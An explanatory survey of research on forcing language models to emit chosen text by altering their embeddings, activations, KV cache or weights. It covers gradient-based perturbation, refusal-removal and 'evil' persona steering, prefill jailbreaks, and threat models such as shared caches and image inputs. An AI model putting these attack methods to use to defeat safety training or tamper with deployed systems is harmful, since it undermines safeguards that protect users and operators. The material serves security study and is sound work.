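# Whether attackers with access to a language model's internals can force it to emit any chosen text

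## How a language model produces text and where an attacker could alter it

A large language model is a program that writes by prediction. It computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats. Between input and output, it works with numbers, mostly arranged in long lists called vectors. Most attempts to make models misbehave use prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around a model's safety training. Someone who can change the numbers directly has much finer control. The open questions are whether such a person can make a model emit any text they like, word for word, and who is in a position to try. A proof can settle whether a suitable alteration exists, an experiment can test whether anyone can find it, and vulnerability records can show whether an outsider could get it into a running system.

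### From a prompt to the next word

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, when it completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Other language models work in broadly the same way, because nearly all of them share one design, the transformer.

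The software first splits the sentence into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a web tool for inspecting models, shows ten tokens for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that anyone can download. There is one for each word and one for the colon, plus a marker for the start of the text. Some words are split into more than one token. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a teaching tool built on the older model GPT-2, gives the example of "empowers", which becomes "em" and "powers".

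The model then looks up each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, in a large table with one row per token. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* prints out GPT-2's table, which has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. The model adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence. From here on, "Dallas" is represented by 768 numbers, and no later step in the computation checks that those numbers came from the table.

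The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at each position, and this running total is called the residual stream. The vectors at each position and layer are the model's activations.

Attention computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it adds to the current position. In the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found activity that represents Texas, although the word does not appear in the prompt. This activity combined with activity for "capital" to favour "Austin". They also found a more direct association between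 the prompt and the answer, operating alongside these two steps.

A token can draw only on tokens before it, so the keys and values for "Dallas" stay the same however long the text grows. Serving software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, rather than recomputing them for every new word. The model reads this cache each time it processes a new token.

After the final layer, the model takes the vector at the last position, here the one for "is", and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the scores to probabilities. In the notation of *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025), the probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*b*·*h*ᵢ), where *b* is the final vector and *h*ᵢ is the vector that represents token *i* at the output. Anything an attacker changes inside the model affects the next token only through *b*.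 If *b* has a larger dot product with the vector for "Sacramento" than with any other token's vector, "Sacramento" becomes the most likely next token.

The software then picks a token. Many services draw one at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less probable tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Either way, the software appends the new token, here "Austin", to the text and repeats the process with the longer text as input.

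Greedy decoding turns the model into a function, in which a given input yields one fixed text. Real services fall short of this, mainly because a server handles several requests in one batch and the batch size changes with the load, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computer addition rounds, a different order can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an optional mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program, that removes this effect but slows the program down by about 34% on average. Without such a mode, a text that someone has forced in the laboratory may come out differently on a busy server if any of its tokens scored only slightly higher than an alternative.

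### Four places to change the numbers

The earliest place an attacker could alter the process is the input embeddings. The attacker can add a perturbation, a change that leaves the weights as they are, to the vector for "Dallas" and let the rest of the model run as usual. The altered vector need not correspond to any word. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, ran most of the paper's experiments directly after the embedding table. Developers also tune input vectors, instead of words, to improve a model at some task, a method called "soft prompting".

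An attacker could also intervene earlier, by altering the activations between layers. Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", to find the activity that represents California. They then ran the unchanged Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas activity and adding the California activity, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, notably when the new concept was not a US state and so fitted the sentence less well.

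The position of a change can matter as much as its content. In another experiment, the model would normally have ended a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for that word, the line ended in "habit", and when they added activity for "green", it ended in "green". These changes had an effect only at the line-break token between the two lines.

The KV cache is a third place an attacker could alter. Editing its stored keys and values leaves the visible prompt intact but changes what the model uses to compute every later token. Changes to activations also carry over into the cache. If the vector for "Dallas" changes in one layer, so do the keys and values that the model computes from it, and these stay in the cache for the rest of the text. One alteration near the start can therefore affect a long passage afterwards. Some services also reuse parts of the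 cache between customers, so more people might be able to reach it.

The weights are the last place an attacker could intervene. They are the fixed numbers that training produced and that define the model. Changing them, for instance by training the model further on new examples, affects every prompt and every user of that copy until someone restores the original weights. A perturbation to embeddings, activations or cache lasts only as long as the request or cached entry it affects, unless the attacker applies it again.

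### Why vectors are easier to search than words

An attacker who knows where to intervene must still find which numbers to write, and the gradient makes this search practical. For every number in a vector, the gradient gives the rate at which the probability of the target text rises or falls when that number changes slightly. Because transformers consist almost entirely of smooth operations, software can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. The attacker moves each number slightly in the direction that makes the target text more likely, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

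An attacker can't adjust a token gradually. They can only replace "Dallas" with another token, which has its own distant vector, and the sure way to learn whether the swap helps is to try it. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, too many to try them all. Gradients can still suggest promising swaps, and Jiang and Haghtalab describe a line of jailbreak research that uses them this way. But the point a gradient leads to usually doesn't match any token's vector, so the attacker has to settle for a real token near it.

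Fort compares attacks on tokens and activations by how much information the attacker controls. Choosing one token out of about 50,000 fixes roughly 16 bits. Setting one activation vector of 512 numbers, at 16 bits each, fixes 8,192 bits, about 500 times as many, though a trained model probably does not use all that precision. On a very small model with vectors of that size, Fort had to swap about eight input tokens to force a single output token, whereas changing about a twenty-fourth of one token's activations was enough. Fort concludes that cutting text into tokens is itself a strong defence, because it removes most of the attacker's control. This defence is unintended, and it protects only systems in which the attacker is confined to text.

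The technique comes from image recognition. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find small changes to an input that changed a classifier's answer. In images, these changes could be too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST (2025), recounts this history and explains that images came first because pixel values vary continuously and text does not. A language model's vectors also vary continuously, so an attacker can adjust them much as they would pixels, but the set of possible outputs is far larger.

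### Exact text, behaviour and breakage

Reports that someone "controlled" a model's output cover at least three different achievements.

In exact-text forcing, the attacker chooses a full text in advance and makes the model emit it token for token. Fort uses a typical test for success. Under greedy decoding, every target token must be the most probable one given the context and the target tokens before it, or the attempt fails. The targets in Fort's experiments were mostly random strings of tokens, so the model's tendency to produce plausible sentences did not help.

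Forcing a behaviour requires less precision than forcing exact text. The attacker makes the model comply with a request, change the subject or change its attitude, and the model supplies the words. The standard method is steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed such directions by subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for a contrasting one. When they added a "weddings" direction at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude normally declines to answer questions about a person it has no information on, such as one "Michael Batkin". When researchers switched on the internal features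 that mark a name as familiar, Claude answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess, a detail the researchers had not specified.

Disruption is the easiest of the three, because large or random changes to a model's numbers can turn its output into nonsense without any search or target. For predictive systems such as classifiers, NIST's taxonomy similarly distinguishes attacks on availability, which stop other people getting reliable service, from attacks on integrity, which change the output to serve the attacker's objective. Garbled text on a shared server harms its users, but it isn't evidence that an attacker could have chosen the words.

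An attacker who can force any exact text can also force text that looks like compliance, but they must already know what it says. An attacker who can force only behaviour may get the model to write things they did not know, so exact-text forcing does not provide everything that forcing behaviour does. Attackers can also combine the two. Jiang and Haghtalab describe jailbreaks that force only a short agreeable opening to get the continuation that the model then writes in its own words.

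### Who can reach the numbers

An attacker with white-box access can read or change a model's weights or activations, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST defines the two terms by what an attacker knows, and separately lists what an attacker can control, such as the model's parameters, its source code or just the queries.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but this doesn't give them control over other people's copies of it. Suppose a company offers a chatbot built on such a model. An attacker could use the downloaded weights to work out which perturbation would force a given sentence, but couldn't apply it to the company's chatbot because the chatbot accepts only text.

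| Who | What they can reach | Whose output they can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a downloaded model | Embeddings, activations, KV cache and weights | That of their own copy |
| Intruder or insider on a serving machine | Anything from one region of memory to the whole model, depending on their privileges | Other people's |
| Another customer of a shared service | Their own requests; other customers' data only through a flaw or a shared cache | Other people's, if such a route exists |
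| Ordinary user with a text box | Tokens, plus images or files where the service accepts them | That of their own conversation |

Someone who has downloaded a model can alter its internals without breaking into anything and without much expertise. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a free research library that lets people change a model's internal features while it generates text, and it supports models of up to 14 billion parameters. This attacker defeats the developer's safety training, and the output appears on the attacker's own screen.

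An intruder or insider on a serving machine threatens other people, but the more control they have, the less they need to perturb the model's vectors. Someone who runs the serving software can replace the model's answer before it reaches the customer. Perturbing vectors is useful mainly to an intruder with partial access, for example to a region of memory but not to the program that returns the text, or to one who wants the model to generate the words in the ordinary way.

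An attacker who is another customer of the same service can at first only submit text. But in multi-tenant serving, many customers' requests run on the same model, memory and caches, so a fault in keeping them separate could expose one customer's numbers to another.

Jiang and Haghtalab note that their proofs assume direct control of the input embedding vectors, which typical deployments do not give users. Fort points to two exceptions. The first is that some retrieval systems, which look up documents to help a model answer, feed those documents in as vectors, so whoever controls the retrieval pipeline controls some of the model's input vectors. This does not apply to systems that paste the document in as text. The second is that models that accept pictures turn them into vectors and place these among the text's vectors. Fort treats this as direct access to activations, which is a little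 strong, since the user chooses the pixels and an encoder computes the vectors from them. But pixels vary almost continuously, so an attacker who has a copy of the encoder and the model can compute gradients through both and use them to adjust the pixels.

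## What mathematical proofs say about which outputs are reachable

An attacker who can write one vector into a model controls a fixed number of bits, which limits how much text they can dictate. Below that limit, the proven results depend on what the attacker can set and on whether the attacker must match the model's internal vectors or only its output text.

### How much text one vector can select

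A vector of *d* numbers with *b* bits each can take at most 2^(*db*) values. Under greedy decoding each value leads to one text, so an attacker who controls only that vector can produce at most 2^(*db*) texts. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ᴸ texts of *L* tokens. The attacker can reach all of them only if *V*ᴸ ≤ 2^(*db*), or equivalently *L* ≤ *db* / log₂(*V*).

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate how many tokens a single vector can fix, using the vector size of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama model. Each vector has 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. Choosing one token out of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so a single vector can fix at most about 1,931 tokens. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, whose vectors have 16,384 numbers, the same formula gives a limit of about 15,400 tokens.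 Kuratov and colleagues measured capacities well below these limits.

Past the limit, each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by 128,256 while the number of possible vectors stays the same, so the share of texts an attacker can reach falls rapidly. At 2,000 tokens, a vector of 2,048 numbers can select at most one text in about 10³⁵². This count shows that nearly all texts longer than the limit are unreachable, but it doesn't rule out any particular one. If the model would have written a long passage anyway, the attacker can get it without using any of the vector's bits.

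Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extend the argument to whole prompts. They assume that input vectors differing by less than some small amount *ε* have the same effect on the model, and that the model's vectors stay within some radius *r*. A prompt of *m* vectors can then produce at most (1 + 2*r*/*ε*)^(*dm*) different texts, so the length up to which every text could be reachable grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt. The theorem lets the attacker set all *m* vectors freely, so it also covers the special case of prompts made of ordinary tokens. Compared with the behaviour of real models, the bound was too high by a factor of less than ten.

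They also prove that a transformer can produce only a finite number of texts, however long the prompt. Attention averages over token positions, and a model with limited precision can distinguish only a finite number of averages. The limit also constrains random sampling. If no prompt makes greedy decoding produce a text, then for every prompt at least one token of that text is not the most probable choice. That token's probability is at most 50%, so the probability of the whole text is also at most 50%.

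A change of fixed size, such as one perturbed embedding or one rewritten cache entry, therefore cannot force every possible text when length is unlimited. An attacker who can write a new vector at every step does not have this limit, because each vector holds 32,768 bits and specifying the next token takes only 17.

### Why a suitable input exists

Counting does not show whether a model can get near its limit, because the model could ignore most of what an attacker writes into it or map many different inputs to a few outputs. In August 2025, Jiang and Haghtalab proved that the standard transformer design does not restrict its output vectors in this way if the attacker can choose every input vector.

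Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem depends on how most current models combine normalisation with the residual stream. Before an attention layer or a multi-layer perceptron processes a vector *x*, the model makes a normalised copy, LN(*x*). It subtracts the average of the numbers in *x*, rescales the result to a fixed length, and applies learned multipliers and offsets. The layer or perceptron, *f*, computes an adjustment from this copy, and the model adds it to the original *x*, giving *x* + *f*(LN(*x*)). Jiang and Haghtalab prove that this function is surjective for any continuous *f*, which means that for every output vector *y*, at least one input *x* produces it.

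The proof begins with a bound on the adjustment. However large *x* is, LN(*x*) stays inside a ball of fixed size. A continuous function cannot grow without limit on such a ball, so there is some number *M* that the length of *f*(LN(*x*)) never exceeds. (Real software adds a small constant when it rescales, which keeps LN continuous even where all the numbers in *x* are equal.)

For any target *y*, the attacker needs an *x* for which *x* + *f*(LN(*x*)) = *y*. This is equivalent to *x* = *F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). The length of *F*(*x*) is at most the length of *y* plus *M*, so *F* maps a large enough ball around zero into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. That point satisfies *x* = *F*(*x*), so it is an input that produces *y*.

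The same reasoning works with ordinary numbers. Suppose the adjustment is sin *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and the target is 5. The equation *x* + sin *x* = 5 becomes *x* = 5 − sin *x*, and the right-hand side lies between 4 and 6. It is greater than *x* at *x* = 4, where it is about 5.76, and less than *x* at *x* = 6, where it is about 5.28. The two sides must therefore be equal somewhere in between, and they are near *x* = 5.62. Without the added *x* there would be no solution, since sin *x* never reaches 5.

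The added *x* matters just as much in a transformer, as Jiang and Haghtalab show by removing it. Without it, a two-layer network with the common ReLU activation replaces negative intermediate numbers with zero. If all the weights leading to one of its output numbers are positive, that number cannot fall below a fixed offset, so the network cannot produce any vector with a lower value in that position. With GeLU, a smoother activation, the output number also has a lower limit, because GeLU dips only slightly below zero.

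For some weights, attention alone also cannot produce every output. With these weights, as the vector at a token position gets longer, its share of the average computed at that position shrinks even faster. If the output at the first position is small, the output at the second then cannot be large. Such weights fill a region of positive volume in the space of all possible weights, but the proof does not show that the attention layers in any particular trained model have them. Retention, a simpler form of attention that leaves out the exponential weighting, is surjective on its own for almost all weights.

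These gaps no longer matter once the residual connection and normalisation are in place. The proof requires only that *f* is continuous and that LN is continuous and bounded, so it also covers RMSNorm and other normalisation methods. It extends from one vector to a whole sequence by treating the sequence's vectors as one long vector.

A full model is a stack of such steps, and an argument that works backward from the last one covers them all. Some input to the last step produces the desired output. That input is the desired output of the step before, and so on down to the embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that GPT-style transformers are surjective from input embeddings to final vectors. Safety training cannot remove this property, because it changes the model's weights but not its design.

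### From vectors to generated text

The theorem is about vectors, so to produce chosen text an attacker also needs the final vector *b* to favour the right token. Jiang and Haghtalab give a sufficient condition for this. If a token's output vector has a larger dot product with itself than with every other token's vector, pointing *b* in its direction makes that token the top choice, and lengthening *b* pushes its probability towards 1. If no direction favours a token over all the others, no final vector can make it the single most likely token, even with surjectivity.

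The theorem is about deterministic output, where a suitable input produces the chosen vectors every time. Under random sampling, a language model can in principle produce any text, because it gives every token a probability above zero. But a text of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, would appear on average once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can choose every input vector. Its function takes a sequence of vectors and returns one of the same length, so the attacker sets ten input vectors to get ten chosen output vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab's demonstration on GPT-2, whose targets included a newspaper sentence from after the model's training, also used a freely chosen vector at every position. At 16 bits per number, each GPT-2 vector holds 12,288 bits, while a token needs about 16. Because the attacker's input grows along with the text, the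 theorem does not conflict with the counting limit. The theorem also treats numbers as infinitely precise, so it puts no limit on how much information a vector can hold.

In ordinary generation, by contrast, the attacker may set the prompt, but the model's own output then supplies the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity then fails after two steps. In a GPT-style transformer, every adjustment is bounded, so the output at any position lies within some fixed distance *C* of the input there. The first output vector, *b*₁, becomes the next input, so the second output, *b*₂, must lie within *C* of *b*₁, whatever the prompt was. Any pair of vectors further apart than that is unreachable. In the example with sin *x*, *C* is 1, so an output of 0 could never lead directly to an output of 5.

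Which outputs are reachable depends heavily on whether the model gets a fresh input at each step. In one common design for robot controllers, a transformer reads its own earlier actions, but it also gets a new camera image or sensor reading before each action. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations would make such a model produce it. Whoever controls the observations can compensate at every step for the effect of the earlier actions.

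The failure of surjectivity in text generation, which Jiang and Haghtalab call "arguably reassuring", offers less protection than it might seem to. Their two-step proof feeds back the raw output vector, whereas a deployed model feeds back the embedding of the token it chose. More importantly, the proof shows that some pairs of vectors are unreachable, but not that any pair of tokens is. Halving the length of a final vector halves every token's score, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same. An attacker who can't reach a long vector may therefore be able to reach a shorter one in the same direction, which yields the same token under greedy decoding. So the proofs don't settle whether an attacker who can change only the prompt can force a given text of moderate length.

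Brouwer's theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the input. For a single step, a solution must lie within *M* of the target, but that region is enormous in a space with thousands of dimensions. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that the search may be intractable in the worst case, but they say this is poor protection because attackers need to succeed only in some cases and may have a lot of computing power. Some outputs may also require input vectors that are very large or unlike any that occur in normal use. An attacker who can set the input to any values could still use these vectors, but one who has to keep the change small might not be able to.

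### Why steered activations match no prompt

Someone with only a text box can choose a model's input tokens but not its internal vectors. Researchers who steer a model into misbehaving by changing those vectors often take the misbehavior as evidence that its safety training is fragile. This raises the question of whether some prompt could have put the model in the same internal state. The answer depends on injectivity, the property that different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers have this property.

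They show that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts. The squared distance between the two prompts' final vectors is a function of the model's weights. For standard activation functions such as GeLU, this function is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals its Taylor series around that point.

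Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as sin *x* is zero only at isolated points. So if even one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different vectors, weights drawn at random have zero probability of making those vectors equal. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a finite number of training steps cannot move the weights into the set where the vectors are equal.

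The proof has exceptions. If a developer gives two tokens the same embedding, for example, prompts that differ only in those tokens become indistinguishable. The proof also doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. To see whether real models have collisions, where two prompts produce the same final vector, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from text and code. They compared about 5 billion pairs of final vectors and found no match. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors, and found no match among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs. They found no collisions in quantised models either.

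Injectivity also makes it possible to recover a prompt from its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues built a method that finds, one position at a time, the token whose activations match the recorded ones. On GPT-2, it exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, taking about 28 seconds per prompt on average.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) apply the same mathematics to steering in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so the activations those prompts produce are separate points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering an activation away from one of these points almost surely does not move it to another.

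Their proof compares the steered activation for one prompt with the ordinary activation for another. The squared distance between them is again a real-analytic function, now of both the weights and the steering vector. It is not zero everywhere, because when the steering vector is zero it becomes the distance between two ordinary activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown is not zero everywhere. So for a randomly chosen steering vector, an exact match has zero probability. The same holds across all possible pairs of prompts, because there are countably many pairs and their zero probabilities add up to zero.

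In practice, people usually compute steering vectors from the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts rather than choosing them at random, so the vectors depend on the model's weights. Mishra and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case, under the mild assumption that the prompts in the two sets vary in length and wording. They also consider someone who deliberately picks the vector that turns one prompt's activation into another's. The activations then match at one position but almost surely differ again at the next.

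The theorems concern exact equality, a very strict standard, since rounding alone can make two runs of the same prompt differ slightly. Mishra and colleagues state that their theory does not cover quantisation, and they leave for future work the question of how close a prompt could come to a steered activation. Their experiments measure distances, so they provide more evidence on that question than the theorems do.

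Mishra and colleagues steered small chat models from three families: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. In each model, they removed a direction associated with refusing, so that the model answered harmful requests, and they added a direction associated with an "evil" persona. They used ten prompts for each kind of steering.

They first tried to recover prompts from steered activations with the method of Nikolaou and colleagues. The method recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so trying the whole vocabulary there covers every possible prompt. The test does not rule out a longer prompt that produces a matching activation at a later position.

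Mishra and colleagues then picked the closest token at each position, even though none matched. In most cases this recovered the original prompt exactly, and the model responded to it as usual when run without steering. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them closer to those of any other prompt.

In the other experiment, Mishra and colleagues lengthened the prompts by placing between 1 and 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before each harmful request, a known way to jailbreak a model. If this worked the same way as steering, more examples should have brought the activations closer to the steered ones. In the Llama model they moved further away, even though the jailbreak succeeded more often with 32 or 64 examples. In the other two models they moved only slightly further away. The experiment tested just one family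 of prompts on three small models, but it shows that a prompt can make a model comply without reproducing its steered activations.

### Whether a prompt could still produce the same words

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that an attacker who can input any vectors at all can produce any output vector. If someone steers a model's final vectors, their theorem therefore guarantees that some sequence of input vectors would produce the same result without steering. This is consistent with Mishra and colleagues' finding that almost surely no prompt produces the steered vectors, because a prompt can only use vectors from the model's embedding table.

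In the *x* + sin *x* example, an input of 5.62 gives an output of about 5 if *x* can be any number. If *x* has to be a whole number, just as a prompt has to consist of whole tokens, then 5 gives about 4.04, 6 gives about 5.72, and no input gives exactly 5. But if the model chose the same word for any output between 4.5 and 6, then 6 would work as well as 5.62.

Meyer and colleagues divide the space of a model's final vectors into regions according to which token is most probable, so every vector within a region gives the same next token. For longer texts the regions shrink exponentially, because a vector must also lead to the right token at every later step, but they shrink to single points only at the limit of the model's numerical precision. A steered vector can share a region with a different, ordinary one, so proving that the two vectors differ doesn't prove that they lead to different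 texts.

Mishra and colleagues confirmed this in one of their tests, where they put a steered response into a prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model reproduced the response word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones. In the caption to their main diagram, they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", which goes further than their theorem. This is true of the internal activations, but if "behavior" means the output text, their copying test is a counterexample.

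They also tried to reproduce steered responses without supplying them in full. An automated prompt optimiser wrote a prompt that quoted the opening of the steered response and told the model to continue, but the model refused. Placing 1 to 15 freely adjustable vectors in front of the request also failed to reproduce the responses. The theorem on steering covers only real tokens, so it does not explain this second failure. Kuratov and colleagues got a Llama model of the same size to reproduce passages of several hundred tokens almost perfectly from a single vector, so the search probably failed to find vectors that would have worked.

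Making a model comply is easier than making it reproduce a given response. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their answers with a particular agreeable word, then counted how many of 572 harmful requests the models answered without a standard refusal phrase. For Llama-3-8B, the share rose from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99% under steering. They class this as a black-box attack, although it requires control over the start of the model's answer, which a user typing into a plain text box does not have.

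They repeated the test on a version of the same model that had gone through latent adversarial training, in which developers perturb a model's activations while training it to behave well anyway. Forcing the first word now worked for 0% of requests, but steering still worked for 91%. The theorem on steering applies to both versions, so it cannot explain why forcing the first word worked on one and failed on the other.

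## Experiments that force an exact text

The proofs show that suitable input vectors exist but not how to find them. Since 2023, several research groups have found such vectors by following gradients, in open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. A single vector can make the largest of these models emit more than a thousand tokens of chosen prose without an error. Published lengths range from 11 tokens to about 1,700, partly because the groups used different models, texts, search methods and standards of success.

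### How control grows with the number of vectors

Fort made the first systematic measurements in December 2023. A revised version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), appeared at a machine-learning conference with the same main figures. One demonstration used the prompt "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the vector for "A" made the model continue with "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it output a 40-token poem.

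Fort measured this kind of control in eight models of 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Five are Pythia models, a research family from the non-profit EleutherAI. Two are Microsoft's Phi models, and the eighth and smallest was trained on simple children's stories. In each run, Fort drew a context and a target text at random from the vocabulary, then searched for a perturbation to the embeddings of the first few context tokens that would make the model continue with the target. The score was the share of target tokens that became the model's top choice. Almost all tokens were correct in short targets, but most were wrong in very long ones. Fort defined the limit of the attacker's control, *t*ₘₐₓ, as the target length at which the share fell to 50%.

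This limit grew roughly in proportion to the number of vectors under attack:

*t*ₘₐₓ = *κa*

Here *a* is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker can change, and *κ*, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of target tokens that each of those vectors controls. *κ* varies by model. In Pythia-1.4B, changing one vector gave a *t*ₘₐₓ of 124 tokens, two gave 262, four gave 511 and eight gave 910.

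Fort also varied the fraction *f* of each vector's numbers that the attacker could change, and the number *n* of prompts, each with its own target text, that a single perturbation had to work on. The law then becomes *t*ₘₐₓ = *κfa*/*n*. An attacker who can change only half of each vector can force about half as much text. When one perturbation had to force eight different texts after eight different prompts, the limit in Pythia-1.4B fell to about 17 tokens per text.

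Wider vectors usually gave more control. The multiplier was about 24 for Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 numbers, 36 for Pythia-160M, 70 for Pythia-410M, and 128 for Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors have 2,048. (Fort also gives 119 for Pythia-1.4B, from a fit that leaves out the runs on partial vectors.) But the multiplier was only 105 for Pythia-2.8B, whose vectors are even wider. All these figures mark the point at which half the target tokens are wrong, so an attacker who needs every token to be right could force only a shorter text.

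Fort explains the trend with the same quantities as the counting limit. A vector of *d* numbers with *p* bits each holds *dp* bits, and the *κ* tokens it controls take *κ* log₂(*V*) bits to specify. Dividing one by the other gives the number of bits an attacker must control for each bit of output, which Fort calls the attack resistance:

*χ* = *dp* / (*κ* log₂(*V*))

*χ* was between 16 and 25 in four of the five Pythia models and 15 in the fifth. If *χ* were the same for every model, the width of the vectors would largely determine how much text an attacker could force. But training evidently matters too, because *χ* was 49 for Phi-1 and 27 for Phi-1.5, which have the same number of parameters and the same vector width.

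Fort's average of about eight token swaps per forced token comes from Pythia-70M, where it took about 12 swaps to force one chosen token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. Controlling one bit of output took about 8 bits of input with swaps and 22 with vectors, so swaps had more effect per bit. Fort finds this unsurprising, since the model was trained only on real tokens. Fort used a simple search to find the swaps, and a better one might need fewer.

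### Prose and random words

In February 2025, Kuratov and colleagues reported how much text a language model can recover from one vector at the start of its input. They were studying storage rather than attacks. They searched for a separate vector for each passage and left the model's weights unchanged. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from old books, compared with 1,024 tokens for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 512 for the 1-billion-parameter one. Finding a vector took between about a dozen seconds and 20 minutes on a single data-centre GPU.

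The vector has to supply only what the model would not predict without help. Any competent language model will predict "time" after "once upon a", for example. The models might also have memorised some of the books during training. Kuratov and colleagues checked for this with fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, too late to be in the training data, and the Llama models reached the same maximum lengths.

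The researchers tested sequences of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000 to see how much the vector contributes when the text is unpredictable. These sequences have no grammar or plot, so nearly all the information must come from the vector. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced up to 792 tokens. This may slightly overstate the vector's contribution, because many words span several tokens and the model can often predict the end of a word from its beginning.

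Kuratov and colleagues also measured capacity in bits of surprise. A token carries one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and ten bits if the probability is one in 1,024. By this measure, one vector supplied Llama-3.1-8B with about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. These amounts are nearly the same, although the texts differed in length by a factor of two. The models reproduced a text perfectly if its total surprise was below roughly this limit. An attacker can therefore force a longer text if the model already assigns it a high probability. A false but ordinary-sounding news report would use far less of the capacity than a random password of the same length.

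Fort had briefly tested natural text and found little difference from random tokens. The two results are compatible, because Fort worked mainly with Pythia models, and Kuratov and colleagues also found only a modest difference in those. Pythia-1.4B reproduced 160 tokens of prose and 139 of random words.

Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, much as in Fort's law. With 16 vectors, the 1-billion-parameter Llama reproduced 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as with one. Mamba-1.4B, a non-transformer model without attention, reproduced 512 tokens of prose from one vector, so the effect is not limited to transformers.

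### Whether the whole text comes out

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text length as achievable if the model got 99% of the tokens right under teacher forcing. In this test, the experimenters check at each position whether the model's top choice for the next token is correct. The model always reads the correct preceding text, even if its earlier choices were wrong. Fort's scores come from the same kind of test.

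When a model generates text for a user, it continues from its own output, so after one wrong token it is continuing a different text from the one the attacker chose. If the model predicts every token correctly under teacher forcing, where it is given the correct preceding text at each step, greedy decoding will produce the whole target. But a 1,568-token passage can contain 15 errors and still meet a 99% accuracy threshold, and a single error at the start could be enough to lose the rest.

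*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment, then let the models generate freely, and found that errors usually came early. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1% of tokens right under teacher forcing but 0.4% under greedy decoding, where it always went wrong at the first or second token. Greedy accuracy varied a lot between sets of runs. It averaged 1.3% in another set and 40% in a third, which used 1,568-token passages. The spread in that third set was so wide that some passages must have come out nearly whole while others failed almost at once.

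The earlier result replicated only partly, since a vector that passes the 99% test often can't force the text in practice, but its overall scale held up. Tarasov and colleagues then measured the longest opening of each passage that they could force without errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 1,438 tokens in their main experiment and 1,064 in another, and a modified search raised it to 1,697. Results for individual passages varied by several hundred tokens in either direction.

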